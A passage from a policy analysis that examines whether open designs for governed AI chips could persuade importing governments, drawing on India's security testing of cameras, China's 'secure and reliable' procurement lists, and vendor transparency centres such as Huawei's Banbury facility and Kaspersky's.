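Nationality also seems to matter in practice. According to Reuters, the Chinese company Xiaomi said that officials would not proceed with its application until it gave more details about two contract manufacturers in China. The laboratory indicated that this requirement applied to applications from countries that share a land border with India. By 28 May 2025, laboratories had completed tests for only 35 of 342 applications, and only one of the 35 came from a foreign company. The backlog may partly explain that result. These figures are not enough to determine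 how much India was favouring its own manufacturers without knowing how many foreign companies had applied, or when.

Foreign vendors asked for more time and warned of heavy losses, but India refused to postpone the rules. A country with a large market can therefore obtain access that vendors would not have offered voluntarily. Malaysia has less bargaining power with Nvidia because Nvidia could sell its chips to other customers. However, several importing states could make the same demand together.

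China's lists of "secure and reliable" products put more weight on who controls the technology. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, a state testing agency, published the first list in December 2023. It contained 18 processors, all from Chinese companies such as Huawei and Phytium. The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that, under new purchasing guidance, government agencies above the township level had to require "secure and reliable" processors and operating systems.

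To qualify, a company must give the agency its complete development documents and code, according to the Financial Times. The agency has said that a leading criterion is how much of the design, development and production takes place in China, so a foreign vendor could disclose everything and still rate poorly. The agency signed Microsoft's source-code agreement in 2003 and has had access to Windows source code for two decades, but it did not include Windows on its list of approved operating systems.

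A processor can be under domestic control even if it uses foreign technology. Huawei's Kunpeng processors use Arm's instruction set, and Hygon's grew out of designs it licensed from AMD. Some Chinese buyers also accept Jintide, which combines Intel cores with Chinese security features. The approved processors all have a Chinese company that can continue to develop them. An open design would help such a company if it also came with the right to change and manufacture the product, but an American exporter could not offer that right while using the chip to enforce its own rules.

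The preference for domestic products has since extended to AI hardware. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that China had added AI chips from domestic companies, including Huawei and Cambricon, to an official procurement list for the first time. A good answer to the Chinese regulator's questions to Nvidia about the H20 might therefore have satisfied the regulator's security experts without changing the government's wish to buy Chinese chips.

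### Which importers openness might persuade

These cases support only modest conclusions about AI chips. Huawei and Kaspersky offered unusual access because governments already distrusted them, so they would lose more contracts than vendors nobody had questioned, even if access helped. Microsoft had an advantage because its customers could hardly do without its product. Nobody can say what Britain would have done without the Banbury centre, or whether the United States would have banned Kaspersky sooner without the company's transparency centres.

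Politics also changed while the reviews were under way. The United States banned Kaspersky's software two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and India wrote its camera rules after a deadly border clash with China in 2020. None of these products openly served as another government's enforcement tool, whereas a governed AI chip would.

Any forecast about particular importers is therefore inference. Openness seems most likely to change the decisions of non-aligned buyers such as Malaysia, Brazil and the Gulf states. They want advanced chips, are wary of both Washington and Beijing, and may need evidence to show their own parliaments and companies. Access would help them more if it came with control over updates, because their doubts are about American law as well as the chip. They would also need reviewers. The Banbury centre employed almost 40 people to review one vendor,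 and the 2019 report noted that few candidates had the right skills and could pass security vetting. Smaller states would probably have to share a laboratory or rely partly on published reviews.

Allies such as Japan and the Netherlands would probably buy the chips even if the designs were closed. Their governments already cooperate closely with Washington, so they have less reason to expect it to order a vendor to act against them. They may still worry about accidental flaws and the secrecy of their companies' data. Openness is more likely to affect their terms of purchase, such as which firmware they accept and how much a location check may report, than their decision to buy.

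Open designs are least likely to persuade rival governments. China already prefers domestic processors when it has a choice, and Washington would still control an American mechanism even if its design were published. Openness might make Beijing's accusations of hidden backdoors harder to defend, and it could matter more under a treaty that gave China equal control and put the same checks on American chips. In an ordinary sale, China would probably accept a governed chip only while it needed the computing power and had no adequate substitute.
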